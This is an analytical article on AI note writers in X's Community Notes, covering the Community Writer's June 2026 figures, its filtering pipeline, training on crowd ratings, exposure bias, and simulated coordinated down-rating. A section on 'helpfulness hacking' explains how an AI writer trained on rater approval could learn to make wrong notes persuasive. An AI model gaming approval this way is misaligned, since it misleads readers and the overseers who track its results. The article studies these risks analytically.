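Miller and colleagues measured the system from 2 to 29 June 2026. The Community Writer accounted for:

| | Share of the total on X |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Notes with Helpful status | 52% |
| Views of Helpful notes | 55% |
| Contributors' ratings | 22% |

Based on these shares, a note from the Community Writer was about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as a note from anyone else, and the system produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating. The second figure is high in large part because the Deletion Model removes weak notes before they use up more ratings.

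Success rates are hard to compare because they depend on how many people see and rate each note. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* warns that raw rates reflect limits on rating capacity as well as real differences in quality. For example, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that 13% of their AI writer's notes became Helpful, compared with 18% of human notes, but the AI notes went up later and received fewer ratings. Miller and colleagues therefore also compared only notes that had enough ratings or had otherwise reached an outcome, including deletion. The Community Writer had the highest rate of Helpful notes in that comparison too, and its lead over other AI writers was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

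AI note writing grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported that in the API's first months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. Indicator found that one of these accounts had 174 Helpful notes, while the leading human contributor had 105. The AI account had a lower success rate, however, because it had proposed 1,143 notes and the human had proposed 443. A later Indicator report, in 2026, found that eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes.

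SpaceXAI runs much of the AI note writing on X. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes on more than 1,300 posts a day. If the limit of 500 notes a day applies to each account, that requires at least three accounts. Miller and colleagues confirm that it uses several, and DiResta reported in October that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers.

### Why the June figures do not measure retraining

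The shares measure the whole system, so they can improve for several reasons besides a better-trained writer, most obviously the filters. Across the four feeds, the two language models drafted notes in about 195,500 cases, counting a post again if it came up in another feed. The Community Writer submitted notes in 37,600 of those cases, and 3,500 became Helpful, which is 9.3% of the submitted cases but only 1.8% of the drafted ones.

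If the filters had rejected no drafts that would have become Helpful, they would have raised the success rate fivefold without any change to the writers. The actual increase was probably smaller, since some rejected drafts would have become Helpful. Its size is unknown because nobody rated those drafts.

Choosing among drafts also helps. If each of three independent drafts has a 10% chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A perfect selector would nearly triple the success rate without retraining the writer. ClaimOpinion is not perfect, and drafts from the same model tend to share faults, so the real benefit must be lower.

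The Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model also contribute to the result. Both were trained on past ratings, so part of the benefit comes from learning, but they learn to predict what the crowd will accept and don't improve the notes themselves. Speed matters too. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

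Miller and colleagues paused updates to the code, models and feeds during the four weeks of measurement. This made the system easier to describe, but it means the figures include no comparison between earlier and later versions.

When notes from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20 passed the filters, the system normally submitted only CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it could submit both, which made a direct comparison possible. Neither the main results nor the appendices, which cover quotas and numbers of ratings, compare how the two sets of notes did.

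Even that comparison would have limits. The two models had different prompts, and Miller and colleagues don't say whether CN Grok started out as Grok 4.20. Two notes on the same post also compete for raters' attention. The filters remove bad drafts from both models, so the surviving notes could look alike even if training had greatly reduced the number of bad drafts. A cleaner test would be to give the same prompt to one model before and after training, have each version write about a separate random set of posts, and submit some drafts without filtering.

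### The 86% rise

The other headline figure covers a longer period. The average number of notes reaching Helpful status each day was 86% higher in the four weeks to 20 September 2026 than in the four weeks to 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer was admitted. This includes notes by both human and AI writers.

The figure compares two dates without a control group, and X made other changes between them, including a trial of a new scoring method. The figure is good evidence that X now shows many more notes, but not that AI writers caused the whole increase. It is even weaker evidence that training on ratings did.

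Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but a rough calculation suggests that they also replaced some. The calculation assumes a starting level of 100 Helpful notes a day, all written by people, and a new level of 186. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, it supplied about 97 notes and everyone else about 89, which is fewer than the original 100. Other AI writers account for some of the 89, so the human total would have fallen further. This can only suggest a decline, because it combines a share from June with a volume from September, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of note.

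AI notes may have replaced some that people would otherwise have written. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Another 30% of these posts had no AI note, so people still wrote notes on many posts that the AI writers had missed or declined.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

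In 2025, before any AI writer had joined Community Notes, Li and colleagues proposed training one on ratings, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Li's colleagues included Miller, Baxter and Coleman, who also helped write the 2026 account of the Community Writer.

The proposal adapts a common method for training chatbots, in which a small group of people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chatbot's parameters change to favour answers that score well. For notes, the steps would be:

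1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how various kinds of users would rate a note.
2. Have the language model draft a note, and use the reward model to simulate those users' ratings of it.
3. Calculate from the simulated ratings the i_n that the bridging algorithm would be likely to give the note.
4. Use that score as the reward, adjusting the language model so that drafts with high scores become more probable.

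The simulation allows the model to be trained on notes that nobody has rated. It also rewards broad approval instead of a high average. Suppose the reward model predicts that everyone on one side will like a draft and nobody on the other will. With the baseline of 0.2 from the earlier example, the draft gets a reward of 0.3, however many people from the first side would have rated it. A draft that 80% of each side would like gets 0.6.

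Li and colleagues expected a model that maximised only this score to settle on a safe, bland style. They suggested adding a reward for notes that differ in style, framing or research, so that the model would keep trying new approaches. They also warned that the volume of AI notes could overwhelm raters, and that a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong.

The deployed system follows the broad plan. People and AI writers compete in one pool, only human ratings determine which notes are shown, and Community Notes data trains the main AI writer. It is unclear how closely CN Grok's training follows the four steps. Miller and colleagues call it "post-training", which covers any training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. They could have used reinforcement learning, or trained the model to imitate past Helpful notes, which needs no reward model. They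 mention neither a reward based on i_n nor a bonus for novelty.

Like the proposed reward model, the Helpfulness Rejector predicts the crowd's response to a draft. But it predicts whether the note will become Helpful, while the proposed model would predict ratings by different kinds of user. Miller and colleagues also describe the Rejector only as a filter. The Deletion Model does distinguish between viewpoints, but it uses real ratings after publication and doesn't train the writer.

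The proposal also described an open system in which outside developers' models would compete on equal terms. X's rules prohibit anyone from using its API or content to train a "foundation or frontier model". Outsiders can still put recent results into a prompt, and perhaps train small classifiers, but the rules appear to bar them from building an equivalent of CN Grok. SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer's code, including its prompts and the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model.

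*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a 2026 paper, has since used the method's name for training on citation counts, without notes or a bridging algorithm.

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which gave ratings another way to influence AI notes. A contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and the system revises the draft as ratings and suggestions come in, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. This feedback improves the note itself, whether or not it ever changes the model. Miller and colleagues excluded these notes from the June figures. They are now working on a forum for comparing AI writing techniques directly, which could supply the missing comparison between trained and untrained writers.

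## What goes wrong when crowd approval becomes the training target

A program that learns from Community Notes can judge a note by either its ratings or its final status. In Li and Bakker's field study, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the two measures gave opposite results. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 contributors gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

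Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes:

| Raters' inferred viewpoint | Helpful ratings, average AI note | Helpful ratings, average human note |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Even so, only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes, partly because the AI notes were posted later. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note immediately. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, and the median human note received 51.

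The raters' preference for AI notes was also modest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54.4% of the rest.

### Why status partly measures exposure

The bridging formula's penalty on high scores matters most when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it now works like about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness at all. If a note's k real ratings average r̄ after the program subtracts the effects of leniency and viewpoint, its score is roughly

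i_n = r̄ × k/(k + 9)

A note therefore reaches the threshold of 0.40 only if r̄ is at least 0.40 × (1 + 9/k). That is 0.56 for a note with 22 ratings and 0.47 for one with 51, so the typical AI note needed a higher average rating than the typical human note. Note A in the earlier example, which averaged 0.6 over ten ratings, would score only 0.32 under this penalty and would need 18 ratings at that average to pass. X also runs other scoring models, one of which publishes some notes with fewer ratings, so this formula does not determine the outcome for every note.

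A model trained on note status learns from labels that reflect exposure as well as quality. Suppose two notes have the same average rating of 0.6. The one on a popular post gets 50 ratings and scores 0.51, while the one on a less popular post gets 12 ratings and scores 0.34. The training data label the first a success and the second a failure, although raters liked them equally. From many such pairs, a model that selects posts learns to favour popular ones, and a model that evaluates draft notes learns to favour the subjects and phrasing common on popular posts.

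To remove this effect, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran the scoring program. All the notes on a post then had the same raters and the same number of ratings, so exposure could not cause a difference in their scores. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010 after adjustment for multiple tests).

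The correction discards 87% of the ratings, leaving about eight per note. As a result, few notes reach the threshold (2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human ones, too close to tell apart). The correction also cannot remove the influence of one note on another, since a person who has just read a good note may find a second one redundant.

Two other comparisons support the exposure explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes became Helpful. That comparison is imperfect because Helpful status itself attracts more ratings, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus*. Among notes written within half an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of the AI notes and 20.7% of the human notes became Helpful, but there were only 218 such notes.

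A developer could build the same correction into training by using pairs of notes that the same person rated on the same post. The field study produced 21,978 such pairs, most of them ties.

### Persuasive notes that are wrong

Even after correcting for exposure, ratings measure what raters like, which may differ from what is true. If raters sometimes approve a wrong note because it reads well, training on their ratings will reward whatever made it read well. Li and colleagues, who proposed training AI writers on community ratings, call this danger "helpfulness hacking".

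Suppose a writer submits 1,000 notes, 100 of them wrong. Raters approve 20% of the correct notes and 5% of the wrong ones, so 185 reach Helpful status, of which 5 (2.7%) are wrong. Training then makes the wrong notes as persuasive as the correct ones without making them more accurate. Raters now approve 20% of both, so 200 notes reach Helpful status, of which 20 (10%) are wrong. A developer who tracks only status would see an improvement, because the share of notes that reach Helpful has risen from 18.5% to 20%.

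The tags in Li and Bakker's study suggest that raters favored AI notes for their sourcing and tone. Raters who liked a note credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes on the same posts (58.2% against 51.2%). Raters who objected to a note were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%), but they tagged AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%).

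This is not evidence that the AI notes were less accurate, since tags record only the errors raters noticed. But neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues had experts check the notes. The clearest fault raters found was that a note was "not needed" (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Expert checks of older notes are reassuring. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals assess notes about COVID-19 vaccines, and Miller and colleagues report that 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) compared early notes with professional fact-checks in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, and Laprevotte reports that the two agreed far more often than they disagreed.

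Both studies came before AI writers joined, and vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources. More importantly, approval can be a good sign of accuracy while most writers are trying to be accurate, but it can become less reliable once training pushes a writer to seek approval.

The notes' accuracy also depends partly on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that at least 5% of English-language notes linked to fact-checking organisations. The share was 7% among notes with Helpful status and 1% among those with Not Helpful status. Raters seem to value this kind of evidence, but its supply may shrink as fact-checking projects close.

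*Fact-check?* (2026) covers many more posts but relies on a weaker judge, Grok. It compares Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts with the notes on them. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Individual ratings separated the two groups less clearly. Notes got Helpful ratings 54.7% of the time on posts judged inaccurate and 47.8% of the time on posts judged accurate.

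Some notes on accurate posts are justified, since more than a third of those displayed added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Grok is also poorly suited to judging notes by the Community Writer, which is built on Grok models and may make the same mistakes.

Li and colleagues suggest helping raters with two AI systems, one arguing against a note's evidence and the other defending it. A more direct safeguard would be to have experts check a random sample of Helpful notes and to count any note they find wrong as a failure in training, however highly raters scored it.

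### Partisan rating

Jennifer Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) studied ratings from Birdwatch, the pilot that became Community Notes. *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023) says they found that users were more likely to write negative notes about their political opponents' posts and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. According to Wack, Warren and Alam's *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), the notes were nevertheless accurate. Partisanship seems to have had more effect on which posts got notes and which notes people approved than on what the notes claimed.

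The bridging algorithm discounts approval that is explained by raters' viewpoints, but it cannot correct for which posts people choose to write notes on. If one side has more active writers, its opponents' false posts will get more notes. A model trained to predict which posts get Helpful notes can learn that imbalance, even if both sides agree that all those notes are good.

The formula measures viewpoint on only one dimension, so it still counts a prejudice shared by left and right as agreement. Selvam and colleagues explain that adding dimensions might lead it to bridge differences in taste, such as writing style or humour, that have little to do with ideology.

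In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well the algorithm handles bias. Nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes, so they simulated notes and raters with known values, following the algorithm's own assumptions, and ran X's published code on the resulting ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and only 7% of the notes it published fell below the standard.

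When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, the system failed to publish around 40% or more of the helpful notes, even if every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were below standard. Both kinds of error increased when people mainly rated notes from their own side.

These figures count near misses as errors, because a note with a true score of 0.39 is below the 0.40 standard. In the unpolarised simulation, mistakes lowered the average helpfulness of published notes by only about 1%. The unpublished notes are a bigger problem for training. If 40% of good notes are labelled "not Helpful" and no bad ones are labelled "Helpful", the earlier rule for label errors puts the classifier's boundary at 0.5/0.6, so it would pass only drafts with at least an 83% chance of being good.

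### Strategic and coordinated rating

Well-meaning contributors can also have reasons to rate strategically. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes Rating Impact, a score that X introduced in September 2022. Contributors gain points when their rating matches a note's eventual status and lose them when it doesn't, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. The score is meant to reward accuracy, but it may encourage people to predict how others will rate. If they do, their ratings are no longer independent evidence, and a model trained on them partly learns which verdict contributors expect.

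Truong and colleagues also simulated raters who deliberately mark good notes as unhelpful. They measured how many it would take to keep nearly all the targeted notes unpublished.

| What the hostile raters do | Share of all raters needed |
|---|---|
| Mark down every helpful note, without coordinating | about 12% |
| Mark down helpful notes of one viewpoint, when other raters are unpolarised and unbiased | about 19% |
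| The same, in the most favourable mix of polarisation and bias among other raters | about 5% |

X filters out raters who often disagree with the final results, but in the simulation this failed once hostile raters made up about 12% of all raters, because there were then enough of them to change the results used to judge them. Coordinated raters could cut the publication rate of the notes they targeted from about 20% to 1% while leaving other notes largely unaffected.

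Five per cent of the contributors in X's data would be more than 50,000 accounts, but changing the status of a single note takes far fewer. In Laprevotte's simulation of the core formula, one established account could suppress 24.4% of published notes, and five could suppress 66.4%. Five accounts could get only 4.0% of pending notes published. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes, estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the core formula's threshold.

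All these estimates come from simulations, and most leave out X's other safeguards. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on the live system, but none of the three studies measures how often coordinated groups have changed a real note's status.

As safeguards, X searches for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and runs a second calculation without the most active 0.1% of raters. A Helpful note also needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side. Selvam and colleagues added a check based on ratings that X itself solicits from contributors. If a note's score from these ratings differs too much from its overall score, X does not give it Helpful status. Because attackers cannot choose to be in a random sample, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts if X sampled 1% of contributors.

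This check stops bad notes from becoming Helpful, but it does not restore good notes that attackers have suppressed. The simulations suggest that suppressing good notes is easier than promoting bad ones. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes another defence, which estimates how closely each rater's answers follow the quality of notes. Raters whose answers carry little information would then count for less, as in Dawid–Skene.

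Training a classifier on manipulated ratings can prolong the effects of an attack. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, hostile raters reduced the success rate of targeted notes from 20% to 1%. A filter trained on the resulting statuses would reject similar drafts before anyone rated them, even after the hostile raters had left. Solicited ratings would be safer training labels, but they are scarce. In one set of 11,498 notes that Laprevotte examined, only 635 had the three or more solicited ratings needed for a comparison.

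### Notes that too few people rate

Many notes never get the ten ratings they need, and Wack and colleagues found that this shortage is worse for claims that are hard to check. If it affected all notes equally, it would mainly slow down learning.

Researchers collected 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. Two people from a panel of 382 judged how believable each post was and how hard it would be to fact-check. Of the posts that seemed easiest to check, 9.3% had a Helpful note, compared with 5.0% of those that seemed hardest. The harder posts also seemed more believable. Of the posts judged both hard to check and believable, 4.6% had a Helpful note.

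People proposed as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones. But the best note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each step up the five-point difficulty scale, while the number of unhelpful ratings did not change significantly. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoided the effort of judging notes on harder claims. They also had a language model check the claims and found no reliable sign that the harder ones were more often true.

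Other explanations are possible. Notes on hard claims had fewer links, and raters more often said these notes missed key points, so some may have deserved to fail. Helpful status also draws more ratings, so the lower rating counts could partly be a result of failure. The two judges of each post agreed very little about its difficulty, but random disagreement of that kind is more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one.

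An AI writer trained on note status would learn to avoid these claims, because a note on an obvious falsehood is more likely to be rated Helpful. X strengthens this incentive by letting writers with higher hit rates submit more notes per day. The AI would then write most of its notes on the claims people already handle best, and the fewest on those most likely to deceive readers.

Waiting for more ratings does not solve the problem. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that met the core formula's other main requirements. A third would pass if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least six months old, 44% received no further ratings from eligible contributors after the first day.

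Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if, on each of eight measures, the evidence for it is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already published. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. Also, no rejected note may have had stronger evidence, and an additional strongly negative rating must not change the result.

When Laprevotte applied this rule to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had published. In the solicited ratings, 85.8% of the votes on the added notes were Helpful, compared with 90.8% for X's own. These percentages again measure approval, not accuracy. Used alongside the core formula, the rule also makes it harder to suppress notes through manipulation but easier to promote them. The share of notes that a single account can suppress falls from 24.4% to 5.6%, while the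 share that five accounts can promote rises from 4.0% to 17.7%.

Li and colleagues warned that AI writers could worsen the shortage of ratings, but 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that become Helpful, compared with 17% for the best human writers. To save ratings, they suggest adapting approved notes to new posts that make the same claim, much as Facebook's claim matching reused fact-checkers' verdicts. A poor match could put a note on a post that does not need one, so they want users to be able to reject a match without rejecting the note itself.

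Keeping volunteers is also a concern. Truong and colleagues cite research finding that the share of note authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. People whose notes are never published are less likely to continue, so a system that leaves good notes unpublished may lose some of the contributors it learns from.

### How a system can shape its own labels

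When Miller and colleagues label posts to train the Notable Post Model, they count Helpful notes from any source, including the Community Writer. The model's choice of posts can therefore affect the labels it later learns from. This is an inference from the design, as they do not report measuring the effect.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 posts each need notes equally. Other writers get notes rated Helpful on 20 posts in each group. The model passes only the first group to the Community Writer, which gets notes rated Helpful on another 20. The next training set has 40 successes in the first group and 20 in the second, so the retrained model rates the first group as twice as promising. If people then leave more of the work to AI and their successes drop to 10 in each group, the ratio becomes three to one.

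Miller and colleagues avoid part of this problem by excluding the Community Writer's own notes when they evaluate the model. Excluding those notes from training would introduce a different error, because many of the posts that people left to the AI would then count as not needing a note.

The model is also designed to reject posts with low visibility, since notes on them are unlikely to get ten ratings. This saves raters' time, but the labels partly reflect which posts people will see, so they should not be reused to train a classifier that flags misinformation.

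Early deletion can distort the labels in a similar way. If the Deletion Model removes a good note and the filter that screens new drafts is trained on that note as a failure, the filter may reject similar drafts. Those drafts are then never published, so they can't succeed and correct the error. Notes by other writers supply some of the missing evidence, but only if they resemble the AI's notes.

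X could measure both effects by randomly exempting some posts and notes from its filters. In four weeks of June 2026, the Notable Post Model rejected about 566,000 posts from the largest feed. Exempting 1% of them would send about 5,660 to the drafting models. Among the posts that the model passed, 7.7% led to a submitted note and 0.8% to a Helpful one. If the exempted posts led to Helpful notes at the same rate, they would produce about 46. At a tenth of that rate, they would produce about five. If the exempted posts were no more likely to lead to submitted notes than the posts that passed, the test would add at most about 440 notes over the four weeks, roughly 1% of what the Community Writer submitted. The later filters would have to treat exempted posts like any others. X would also need to solicit ratings for the notes, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish posts that need no note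 from posts that few people see.

For deletions, X could take a random 5% of the notes that the model marks for deletion and leave them up until their status locks, two weeks after they were written. The share of these notes that became Helpful would be the rate of mistaken deletions.

The exempted posts could also improve retraining. Because each rejected post would have a known 1% chance of exemption, engineers could give each exempted post a weight of 100 to represent itself and 99 untested posts. However, weights that large magnify chance differences. With 46 successes, the estimate of how many good posts the model rejects would have a margin of error of about 30%.
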